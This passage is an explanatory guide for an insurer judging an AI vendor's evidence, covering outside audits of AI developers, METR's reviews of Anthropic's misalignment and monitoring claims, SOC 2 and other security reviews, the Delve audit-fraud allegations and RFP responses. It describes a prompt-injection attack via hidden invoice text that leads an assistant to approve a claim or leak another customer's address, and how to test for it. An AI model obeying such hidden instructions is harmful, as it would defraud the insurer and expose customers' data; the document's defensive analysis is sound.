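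Reports by outsiders scored hardly better than reports by developers, averaging about 0.97 across all nine items against about 0.80. Only three reports, all by developers (Cohere and Google), scored any points for integrity, so all seven reports by outside organisations scored zero. Some of the zeros may be harmless, since a government institute may leave out that taxpayers pay its staff because it thinks this is obvious. The sample is small and the scale is coarse, and Staufer and colleagues, like Reed and colleagues with STREAM, scored only what the reports disclosed. Still, a reader of these reports could rarely find out how the developer and the evaluator had come to work together.

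Some outsiders have since become more open. METR (2026) listed its public and non-public evidence separately in its review of a report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. METR also ran a pilot assessment of risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. A reader who trusts METR can therefore treat the public text as nearly complete.

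### Levels of assurance

Readers can learn from disclosures what the evaluators did, but must still judge how much confidence the evaluation justifies. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the most advanced developers.

| Level | Access and evidence | Claim it can support | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly that a particular system has certain properties | The peak of current practice, and the recommended minimum |
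| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Claims about risks across the company as well | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and a wider view of systems, processes and risks | The same kinds of claims, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to uncover deception by the company | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

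An honest company and one that lies skillfully could therefore both pass today's audits. The audits can still be useful, since most errors in safety reports are probably not lies. But an auditor at AAL-1 can't give the insurer much assurance about anything the developer chose to hide.

The proposal covers the whole company because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it, for example if someone steals it. Depending on the audit's level and scope, auditors would see the model's internals, training processes, use of computing power and governance records, and would interview staff. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a correct conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its models and software. They want auditors to state the conditions under which a conclusion holds, with the conclusion lapsing automatically when those conditions no longer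 apply. Hardly any of the documents in the insurer's package will have an expiry rule like this.

Several of the co-authors work for organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from more demand for audits. But they rate the best current practice at the bottom of their own scale, which does not make existing audits look good.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

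A review from October 2026 shows what an outsider can add with limited access. In August, Anthropic had published a 186-page report on the risks from its models between February and July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment, most of which fall into three groups. The first concerns the models' abilities, and here Anthropic thinks strong covert capabilities are unlikely. The second concerns the models' aims. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that they have a severe and pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about, based on its experience with earlier models, its training processes, experiments with deliberately bad training and tests of the models' behaviour. The third concerns safeguards,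 such as monitoring. Anthropic argues that these would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model misbehaved, but rates success as only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment were pervasive and Anthropic had failed to notice it.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* working only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact or block the review, but it made no redactions. After feedback from the company, the reviewers made minor changes to wording and methodology but did not change their conclusions.

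The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public one also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

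A headline such as "METR agrees that risk is low" would be accurate but would leave out the reason, which gets weaker as models improve. The review covers Anthropic's models as of July 2026, so it is not evidence that Fable 5.1 and 5.2, which the company has released since, are safe. The criticism "far from adequate" applies to Anthropic's case against misalignment, and the reviewers did not find that the models were misaligned. If Anthropic's methods would have rated the risk "low" almost as often when it was higher, that rating is weak evidence, even if it is correct.

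With the examples withheld, someone who read only the public report would have thought too well of the monitoring, even if every sentence in it was true. The public part of a safety report will tend to look better than the whole, because companies have good reason to keep the details of a weakness secret while they could still help an attacker, and much less reason to hide a strength. Readers can correct for this a little by trusting heavily redacted sections less. An outsider who has read both versions can correct for it much better, and can say publicly whether the full version looks better or worse without revealing the details.

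Readers then have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, since they can't check the withheld examples. This is close to the middle tier of disclosure that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose. The evidence also still comes from Anthropic. The reviewers could notice differences between the internal and public versions, but they had little chance of finding anything Anthropic had left out of both.

METR had far more access for its next assessment, which is the source of the estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, but readers got less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains its main conclusions in full, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence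 it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so even full access did not settle the matter.

In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Better access probably improved these judgments but made them harder for others to check.

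Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Dmytro Sizov (2026), reporting on the announcement for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, explains that six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic can't block publication. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, and METR may comment publicly on whether a redaction was justified. On access alone, this looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1.

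### Audits that a law or a pledge requires

Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, but Illinois will be the first US state to require outside audits of large developers of the most advanced models. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. California and New York also require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but Latham & Watkins points out that companies write these policies themselves and don't have to hire an auditor.

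Under the Illinois law, the auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety and follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before the governor signed it, says that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer beyond the fee, and that the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must also give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes under the law, though WSGR Data Advisor notes that the developer may impose security and confidentiality rules.

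The law is less demanding about what the auditor must conclude. The auditor must address whether the developer substantially complied with the law and assess its internal controls for doing so. Suppose a developer's safety framework promises to test every new model for weapons skills. An auditor can confirm that the developer ran the tests, but a finding of compliance would not show that the tests were good enough to detect those skills. Like California's law, this one has little bearing on the insurer's assistant.

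The state may not see the full audit either. DLA Piper (2026) found no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to see the unredacted audit reports. Developers only have to keep each report for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards. If regulators see only a redacted version, they will have the same problem as readers of Anthropic's public risk report.

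The federal commitment is quicker but looser. Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, November 2026) explains that the commitments are voluntary and that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. On December 3, the White House set deadlines for the commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

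A company can therefore meet the December deadline, a month before the standards are due, by signing a contract. Neither date is a deadline for an auditor's findings. Anthropic summarises the original pledge as a promise to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators", but an evaluator might run only a single test on a single model. The wording also doesn't specify what the outsiders may examine, how independent they have to be or whether anyone else will read the results.

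### Can an auditor be independent of the company that chose it?

Under both the Illinois law and the accord, the developer hires its own auditor. Critics object that an auditor who can lose the client will not be strict with it. Auditors can also have ties to a developer that don't involve fees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant would generally have to step aside after living with or dating someone at the audited company.

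Gyges wrote this in September, a month before Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access. Anthropic answered part of the objection by giving up its veto. But six people are still a small team for a company of that size, and Anthropic still decides whether they stay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors, because their power comes from the law.

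Defenders of paid audits mostly offer four remedies. The easiest is disclosure, which clearly does some good, since Gyges could quote METR's own statement about its ties. But disclosure only helps readers allow for a bias that is still there. Judging by the audit card scores, evaluators have also seldom disclosed how they were chosen and paid.

Common standards would do more. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also propose a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of US public companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. But nobody has yet agreed what a good audit of catastrophic risk looks like. If the standards come too early, auditors may apply them mechanically, which Brundage and colleagues also fear.

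Liability gives auditors a reason to be careful. An accountant who carelessly approves false accounts may have to compensate investors, and AI auditors could face similar claims. Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors from liability only if they work in good faith and follow established best practices. Liability probably works better for common failures than for rare ones. If an auditor wrongly approves a login system, someone may break in within a year, but wrongly approving a developer's defences against a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe will most likely never be found out.

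When auditors rotate, they have less time to become friends with the people they examine, and they know that a successor will look at their work. US law requires the partner who leads a public company's audit to hand over after five years. Brundage and colleagues suggest a related rule, a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. Both rules have a real drawback in AI, because few people have the necessary expertise and a new team needs time to learn how a developer works. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts that year. A new reviewer would lack METR's experience.

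All four remedies leave the choice of auditor with the developer. It would be better if someone else chose, such as a regulator that assigned auditors and paid them from an industry-wide levy. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, but neither Illinois nor the accord's timetable provides for an alternative.

Until that changes, it makes sense to give an outsider's agreement with a company somewhat less weight than its criticism. METR's reviewers called Anthropic's report far from adequate while Anthropic still had the power to block them, and people who wanted only to please the company are unlikely to have written that. But friendly ties could have influenced their agreement that the risk was low.

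## What does a security review say about an AI product?

Auditors have had set criteria for ordinary software companies for years, but nobody has yet agreed what a good audit of an AI developer looks like. A security review may therefore be the only document in the insurer's package that an outsider has signed. The insurer has good reason to want one, since claims letters contain medical and bank details. But the review mostly covers the vendor's staff, procedures and computers, and much of it would be the same if the product contained no AI.

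### The main kinds of review

| Review | What the examiner looks at | Examiner | Period | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | The description of the system and the design of the controls | An accounting firm | A single date | A signed opinion |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | The same, and whether the controls operated | An accounting firm | Commonly 3 to 12 months | A signed opinion, with a list of tests and results |
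| ISO 27001 | How the company manages information security | A certification body | Usually a three-year certificate with yearly checks | A certificate that the management system conforms to the standard |
| ISO 42001 | How the company manages AI | A certification body | The same | The same |
| Penetration test | Whether specialists can break in | Usually a hired security firm | Days or weeks | A list of flaws, ranked by severity |
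| Security questionnaire | Whatever the questions cover | The vendor's own staff | The day they fill it in | Answers such as "yes", "no" and "not applicable" |

SOC 2 auditors use the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), which allows them to examine an entire company, one division, one function or a particular type of information. A vendor can therefore have a SOC 2 report that doesn't cover the product it is selling. Vendors also often call themselves "SOC 2 certified" or "SOC 2 compliant", and both phrases are wrong. A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion, which may contain reservations. It is not a certification, as Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* explains, and examiners never use the word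 "compliance" in one, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*.

A company can get an ISO 27001 certificate from a certification body it hires. The International Organization for Standardization writes the standard but doesn't certify companies. The standard requires a company to assess the risks to its information, choose controls, and keep checking and improving them. The company must also list the controls it uses and justify the ones it leaves out. A buyer usually receives only the certificate, which states the scope in a sentence or two and gives no test results, so it is less informative than a SOC 2 Type 2 report.

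ISO 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same approach to AI. A certified company has to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and manage both for as long as it runs them. If the vendor's procedures require staff to check every new version of the assistant for unequal treatment of customers, the certification auditor can confirm that staff ran the checks and dealt with the results. But the standard sets no maximum error rate, so a careful company could legitimately hold the certificate even if its assistant is mediocre.

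ContractPodAI, which sells AI-based contract management, hires an outside firm for a penetration test every year. According to ContractPod Technologies' *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025), the testers first look for weaknesses and then try to exploit them, acting as a disgruntled insider or an attacker who has already got into the network. The company also runs a monthly vulnerability scan, in which software searches for weaknesses but nobody tries to exploit them. A buyer should check which of the two a vendor means, since a scan costs much less. ContractPodAI specifies the method its testers use, which is normal but gives a vendor some room to steer them away from weak spots.

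Questionnaires are the weakest evidence in the table because the vendor answers for itself. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes a widely used one for cloud services, the Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire. In 2025 it added an AI version, which also covers the security of models and their suppliers. These questionnaires are useful for comparing vendors because they all answer the same questions, and a specific answer is easier to disprove than a slogan. If a vendor says it tests its assistant against hostile instructions, the insurer can ask for the last test report.

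### How to read a SOC 2 report

ContractPodAI's report is a good example because the company's product resembles the insurer's assistant. The report covers the twelve months ending September 30, 2024, and the auditor signed it a week later.

In a three-page opinion, the auditor finds in the company's favour on the description, the design of the controls and their operation. All three conclusions hold "in all material respects", and the auditor aims for "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence but not certainty. A reader should first check whether the auditor has reservations. An opinion is "qualified" if the auditor finds that the company met the criteria except in some respect, and "adverse" if the failures are serious and widespread.

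The company writes the system description itself. ContractPodAI's description includes Leah, an "artificially intelligent contract analyst" that reads contracts for key dates and obligations and enters them in the contract record. It also says Leah "will permanently transform contract creation and automation". An auditor signed the report containing this description, but the auditor's opinion supports only the claim that ContractPodAI built and ran the system it describes. The opinion doesn't show how often Leah gets a date right, which is close to what the insurer wants to know about its own assistant.

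This is because of the criteria ContractPodAI chose. Its report has about 100 pages of security tests but does not cover processing integrity, the category closest to accuracy, which concerns whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. Even an audit of processing integrity would not have produced an error rate, because an auditor could confirm that staff checked 50 of Leah's answers every week, as the company's controls required, without measuring how many of the other answers were wrong.

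The auditor did not examine the services or controls of Microsoft's Azure cloud, which ContractPodAI runs on, so the opinion holds only if Azure's controls also worked. The opinion excludes no other supplier by name, but ContractPodAI's list of software includes OpenAI and Anthropic as providers of "Large Language Model Services". A customer who wants to know how long either company keeps contract text, or whether it may train on it, has to ask for that company's own reports and terms. The same is probably true of most AI products built on another company's model.

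The opinion also assumes that customers applied the controls the report assigns to them, and the auditor did not test those either. The insurer might, for example, have to tell the vendor when an employee with access leaves. If the insurer forgets, that person could still read claims files even though every control at the vendor worked as described.

The longest part of a Type 2 report lists the auditor's tests and their results, where a failure appears as an "exception". A report can contain several exceptions and still have a clean opinion. Auditors often test only a sample. Suppose an auditor picks 25 employees who left during the year and finds that the vendor closed all their accounts on time. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 11%, the 95% upper confidence bound given by 1 − 0.05^(1/25). "No exceptions noted" may also mean that the auditor had nothing to test, for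 example because no security incident occurred.

Finally, the dates of a Type 2 report matter because it can cover a short period and its conclusions get weaker with age. ATPI (2025), on a travel company's booking system, covers only the three months to the end of February 2025. ContractPodAI's auditor warns that controls may become inadequate as conditions change, or that people may stop following them. Vendors often write a letter stating that nothing important has changed since the last report, but the letter doesn't include an auditor's opinion. An AI product can change a great deal in that time, and the insurer would receive the same report even if the vendor replaced its model the week after the period ended.

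### What security controls don't reach

A clean SOC 2 Type 2 report is good evidence that the stated controls met the chosen criteria, within a stated scope and period. A Type 1 report is evidence only about the controls' design. Neither shows by itself that the assistant is accurate, that it serves customers with poor English as well as it serves others, or that it won't produce harmful answers.

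Security controls also miss one of the main attacks on AI products, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. For example, a customer could send the insurer a repair invoice with a line in white letters that tells the assistant to approve the claim or to include another customer's address in its reply. Most access controls check who is asking and what they may see. The attack could succeed even if every control worked, because the customer has a valid account, the invoice arrives through the proper upload page, and the assistant has permission to read the claims database.

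Ordinary controls can still limit the damage. If the vendor lets the assistant read only the logged-in customer's file, a hidden instruction can't make it reveal anyone else's. An auditor could examine that restriction in a SOC 2 engagement, so the insurer should look for it among the controls. The vendor could also add a control requiring staff to test the assistant against hidden instructions before each release. The auditor would check that staff ran the tests, but the insurer would still need to see the results.

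A penetration test can produce those results if its scope includes the assistant as well as the website and network. Suppose testers plant hidden instructions in 100 invoices and the assistant obeys seven. This proves that the flaw exists in that configuration, and the vendor can start to fix it. If the assistant obeys none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3% on the success rate, but only for attacks like those the testers tried. Attackers may do better with methods discovered after the test. The insurer should therefore ask what the testers attacked, how long they spent and whether the vendor has changed the assistant since.

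The insurer can learn little from even a good attack test about ordinary mistakes, or about whether the assistant treats groups of customers equally. It should judge tests of accuracy and fairness as evaluation reports, even if the vendor puts them in the same folder as its security reviews.

### The Delve affair

All this assumes the auditor did the work. In March 2026, an anonymous author accused Delve, a start-up that sold software for getting through SOC 2 and similar reviews, of producing reports without real audits.

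Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar dropped out of MIT in 2023 to found Delve. The company soon reached a valuation of $300 million and joined the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper. Delve's clients included AI companies such as Lovable and Wispr Flow, so buyers of AI products may have relied on its reports.

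The first accusation came in December 2025, when an unknown sender emailed a few hundred of Delve's clients, claiming that a public Delve spreadsheet linked to their audit reports and that the reports were fraudulent. Kaushik replied that the claims were false and the audits valid, but acknowledged that human error had exposed a document with links to "draft audit reports".

DeepDelver then set out the allegations in detail in *Delve*, a long Substack post. DeepDelver had worked at one of Delve's clients and compared notes with people at others. The leaked material contained 494 SOC 2 reports, and DeepDelver found the same sentence about device security in 493 of them. Two other stock sentences, one of them ungrammatical, appeared in 492 and 493 reports. The claim that 493 of 494 reports were nearly identical comes from these counts. Shared sentences are fairly weak evidence of fraud by themselves,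 since these came from the system description, which the client writes. DeepDelver accepts that some rival tools also help clients draft that part.

The allegations about the auditors' part are more serious. DeepDelver found the same tests and results in all 259 Type 2 reports. In every one, the auditor could not test certain controls because nothing had happened during the period: no security incidents, no significant changes in key staff and no departing customers. If each company independently had a 90% chance of keeping all its customers for three months, the chance that all 259 did so would be 0.9²⁵⁹, or about one in 700 billion. With a 99% chance for each company, it would be about 7%, so the customer result alone could be a coincidence. It is harder to explain why all 259 reports made the same mistake of listing cybersecurity insurance as a control but giving as its test result that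 no incidents had occurred, which has nothing to do with whether the company was insured.

DeepDelver also alleges that the conclusions came before the evidence. Some drafts already contained the auditor's tests, results and final opinion before the client had filled in its company description or signed anything. In other drafts, the client's name was a string of random letters such as "sdf", apparently left over from someone testing the software. DeepDelver compared several drafts with the final reports and found no difference except the auditor's signature, which suggests that auditors did not rewrite those drafts.

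DeepDelver makes further accusations based on their own time as a client. They say that the software offered ready-made minutes for board meetings that never took place, and that Delve accepted an automated scan in place of the 200-hour penetration test it had sold. They also say that the client's public "trust page" listed security measures before staff had done any work. When buyers sent security questionnaires, Delve's AI tool reportedly used the client's template policies to answer about 70% of the questions, and its answers described a penetration test that nobody had carried out. If this account is accurate, one false policy could produce false answers in many buyers' questionnaires.

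Delve called the post "misleading" and said it contained "a number of inaccurate claims", The American Bazaar reported. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the company attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Delve also argued that it only connects customers with independent auditors. A timeline by Infinity Compliance quotes it as saying "We have never signed an audit report" and notes that it compared itself to tax software. *The Delve Scandal* also reports that Lovable, Wispr Flow and another client, 11x, announced moves to rival platforms.

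On April 3, the founders described the posts as "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower". The next day, Delve confirmed that it had parted ways with Y Combinator. Kaushik apologised for shortcomings during a period of rapid growth, which is consistent with either side's account. He promised a new network of auditors and free repeat audits and penetration tests for all customers.

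AICPA says on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it does not name. It can act against its own members and refer unlicensed auditors to state boards of accountancy. Neither the inquiry nor the departure from Y Combinator is a finding.

The evidence supports some of the allegations better than others. Kaushik's own email makes it likely that the leaked drafts were genuine, and DeepDelver posted the files, so anyone can check the matching text. The files don't show what the auditors did outside them, or whether Delve's leaders intended to deceive anyone. The allegations about the ready-made minutes and the missing penetration test rest mainly on screenshots and testimony from an anonymous and unhappy former client.

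### Which checks could have caught it?

A single report might have made a careful reader suspicious. The test result for the insurance control was about something else, and the infrastructure description listed a database, networking devices and "virtual servers, etc.", which could describe almost any software company. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, recommends asking whether the report fits the specific system and whether the tests fit the controls, and these questions would have exposed both faults. The auditor's opinion would not have helped, because an honest auditor uses nearly the same standard wording.

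A large buyer could have done better by comparing reports from different vendors. A month before DeepDelver's post, Terry O'Brien, an auditor at the compliance firm Schellman, described the problem in the Journal of Accountancy without naming any company: "You can compare any five of their reports, and they're all exactly the same". Accountants now use a similar check on each other. The journal's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes May 2026 guidance that suggests comparing several of a firm's reports, often about five, when the firm's schedule looks unreasonable or there are other warning signs. If the reports, risk assessments and tests are identical, the reviewer should treat the work as failing professional standards.

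Buyers can also look up the auditor in an AICPA database that shows each firm's peer review status and the date of its last review, as the accounting firm Plante Moran points out in *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026). This check would catch a firm that has never been reviewed, but it could easily miss one that had started to rubber-stamp reports, because firms in the programme are reviewed only once every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). The May guidance also warns reviewers that a single SOC 2 file is often not enough to reveal rubber-stamping.

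The price was another warning sign, at least for Delve's clients. DeepDelver's company negotiated a SOC 2 package down from $15,000 to $6,000, with ISO 27001 and the 200-hour penetration test included. If the whole sum had gone to the testers, they would have earned $30 an hour, and nothing would have been left for the two audits. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns that an auditor's independence may suffer if a software vendor sells the examination as part of a bundle and controls the fee, sets fixed deadlines or supplies most of the auditor's clients. A buyer rarely sees the price, but can ask the AI vendor who chose the auditor and who paid.

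The most effective check was probably to ask for the evidence behind the report. DeepDelver recalls that many large customers never opened the report, while others asked for the penetration test or the latest risk assessment. The author's company could not answer honestly without risking the sale, and it lost several deals while trying to catch up.

These checks matter more because vendors choose their own auditors. Suppose proper auditors give a clean opinion to 90% of vendors with good security and 20% of those with bad security. A buyer who starts out 50% confident that a vendor has good security should be about 82% confident after seeing a clean report. Now suppose half of the bad vendors go to an auditor who approves everyone, while the good ones don't. Then 60% of bad vendors get clean reports, and a clean report should raise the buyer's confidence only to 60%. A few careless auditors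 can therefore make all the reports much less informative, unless buyers can tell which auditors they are. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from a security research firm, adds that companies that relied on flawed reports may face liability themselves.

### The case for security reviews

A SOC 2 report is better evidence than most of the other documents in the insurer's package. The developer of a model card chooses its own tests and usually grades them itself, whereas a SOC 2 auditor has to follow criteria that neither the auditor nor the vendor wrote, list the tests and sign the result. The vendor still chooses the categories, but readers can see which ones it left out. The chief executive of Coverbase complains in Corporate Compliance Insights that once a vendor hands over its SOC 2 report, everyone "breathes a little easier and moves on", but that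 is a complaint about how buyers use the report.

Signing the report also exposes the auditor to penalties. A state board can discipline a licensed accountant, and the AICPA can act against its members. These processes are slow, and accountants have their own interest in defending expensive audits against cheap software. But DeepDelver's 259 reports could be called deficient only because there is a standard for what an auditor must do. No such standard would apply to a statement on the vendor's website that "we take security seriously."

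KPMG's *Beyond compliance* notes that financial auditors also use SOC reports when they audit companies' accounts. KPMG sells such reports, but its point is reasonable, since hundreds of customers can't each send a team to inspect the same cloud provider. Even a report with exceptions can be useful to them, because it shows where the auditor looked and what the vendor needs to fix.

A breach of the insurer's claims files could be as damaging to it as a wrong deadline. The insurer should want a recent Type 2 report that covers the assistant, a separate report on the model's provider, and a penetration test that includes hidden instructions. If the auditor is competent, the insurer could learn from these much of what it wants to know about how well the vendor protects customers' data.

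## Is an RFP response evidence or a promise?

The RFP response is the only one of the five documents in the insurer's package written to answer the insurer's own questions. The insurer can ask exactly how often the assistant gives customers a wrong deadline. How much it can rely on the reply depends on who wrote it, what they knew and whether the reply becomes part of the contract.

### How vendors produce their answers

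A buyer sends its RFP to several vendors and sets a deadline for written replies. The buyer's staff score the replies and usually invite the best few vendors to give demonstrations. The buyer then negotiates a contract with the winner. Private buyers can change these steps, but public buyers have to follow procurement rules.

The vendor's sales staff usually manage the RFP response. They typically reuse stored answers from earlier proposals, sometimes with software that selects or drafts the text, and consult engineers, security staff or lawyers only about new questions. Reuse saves time and keeps the answers consistent, but a stored answer about accuracy may describe a model the vendor has since replaced. Morgan Lewis' *Legal Protections in RFP Responses*, a law firm's advice to vendors, notes that some responses are "created in a hurry" to meet the deadline. Aber Law Firm's *RFP Responses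 Included in SaaS Contracts. WHAT?*, also written for vendors, says that the response is marketing material.

AI adds another difficulty because the vendor often did not build the model. If the insurer asks what data the developer used for training, the salesperson may know only what the developer has published, often a single sentence about public internet data. The honest answer would be "We don't know", but few people want to write that in a document meant to win a sale.

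Some answers are still good evidence. If the insurer asks which model and version the assistant runs on, most vendors will answer truthfully, because a false answer is easy to expose and would embarrass them.

### What 39 vendors disclosed

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, April 2026) is one of the first studies of how AI vendors answer such questions. A team led by Carnegie Mellon University analysed 39 forms that vendors had filled in for US state and local governments, and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

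The form is the GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet. The coalition is a group of more than 600 public bodies that share tools for governing AI. The FactSheet adapts IBM's FactSheets to public purchasing and asks 23 open-ended questions on topics such as the system's purpose, training data, performance and oversight. It is a procurement questionnaire, and a full RFP response would also cover the price, delivery plan and contract terms. Some governments make the FactSheet part of a formal purchase, while others ask for it in early conversations. Vendors also generally have to complete one to join the coalition, which keeps a public registry of completed forms.

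Two of the researchers separately scored each form on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, and then settled their disagreements. A form got 1 on a topic for little or no relevant information, 2 for partial information and 3 for substantive information.

| Topic | Result for the 39 forms | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and its limits | 16 got the top score | A clear account of a tool that helps review building permits |
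| Training data | 22 got the lowest score | "tens of thousands of images" |
| Performance | 21 gave no results | "high accuracy" |
| Governance | Most got the lowest score | A statement that the work was "in progress" |

Of the 21 vendors that gave no performance results, 18 mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. Other vendors gave numbers that meant little. One claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without saying how many questions it asked, who chose them or who graded the answers. No vendor that reported results had used a public test set, so a city could not compare two products or repeat a test.

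Some vendors answered a different question from the one on the form. When asked about performance, one vendor reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". That figure may be true and is useful to a buyer, but it doesn't measure whether the reports are accurate.

These scores, like the earlier ones for model cards, measure only disclosure. The sample is small, and its vendors had chosen to join a coalition that promotes openness. Vendors outside it may well disclose less. But the insurer could offer confidentiality and a large contract, so it might get fuller answers than a city whose forms go into a public registry. The researchers also had to decide which of the 23 questions matched each topic on CDT's scale, and someone else might have matched them differently.

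### Why the answers are thin

Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they worried about public records laws, which can force a government to release what a company sends it. One warned that "what you're putting in could get right into your competitor's hands". Another would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". Vendors that had built their products on someone else's model said they could not see its training data or internal workings, so they had nothing to disclose.

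These reasons better explain why vendors are silent about training data than why they are silent about performance. A vendor that can't see how a developer trained a model can still test its own product on 500 permit questions and count the errors. Publishing the result would reveal very little about the vendor's methods, though a rival could use a poor result in its own sales pitch.

Vendors also saw the form as advertising. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product, and several used promotional language, such as promises to "revolutionize government operations". Some buyers encouraged this. A finance specialist from a city government said they didn't care about the programming and only wanted to know how the product solved the problem. Others wanted technical detail, but many agencies lack staff who can interpret it. The coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete, not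 whether the answers are accurate. Agencies therefore often rely instead on SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates, although these cover other matters.

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the forms work poorly as assessments but are a good way to start a conversation. When a vendor writes, as one did, that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", a city can ask who reviews the outputs, how many they review in an hour and how often they overrule the system. A privacy specialist at one agency recalled a vendor that answered openly, though imperfectly, because it trusted that the questions were not a trap.

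The researchers advise the coalition not to certify products based on FactSheets alone, and advise governments to combine the forms with independent audits, small pilots or tests of their own. This seems sensible, but the case for follow-up conversations with vendors relies on what participants said in interviews. The study did not compare vendors' first answers with their later ones, so it can't show how much more a buyer learns by asking again.

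### When an answer binds the vendor

A vendor's statements, whether spoken or written, are not necessarily binding. In US federal purchasing, an agency can accept a proposal as an offer, but a private buyer usually signs a separate contract after the RFP. Whether the vendor can be held to an RFP answer then depends mainly on three kinds of contract term and on the law of misrepresentation.

The simplest way to make an answer binding is to incorporate the RFP response, which means naming it in the contract as one of the contract's parts. Aber Law Firm warns vendors that a buyer can do this with a single line in the definitions or the list of exhibits. To resist this in advance, vendors can mark each page of the response "Subject to contract" and state that the response does not automatically become part of the final agreement, as Morgan Lewis suggests.

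Incorporating the RFP response into the contract may not be enough if the contract has an order of precedence, which ranks the documents in case they conflict. Suppose the vendor promises in its RFP response to report a breach within 48 hours, but the main agreement requires notice only "within a reasonable time". If the main agreement ranks first, the vendor can argue that the 48-hour promise no longer applies.

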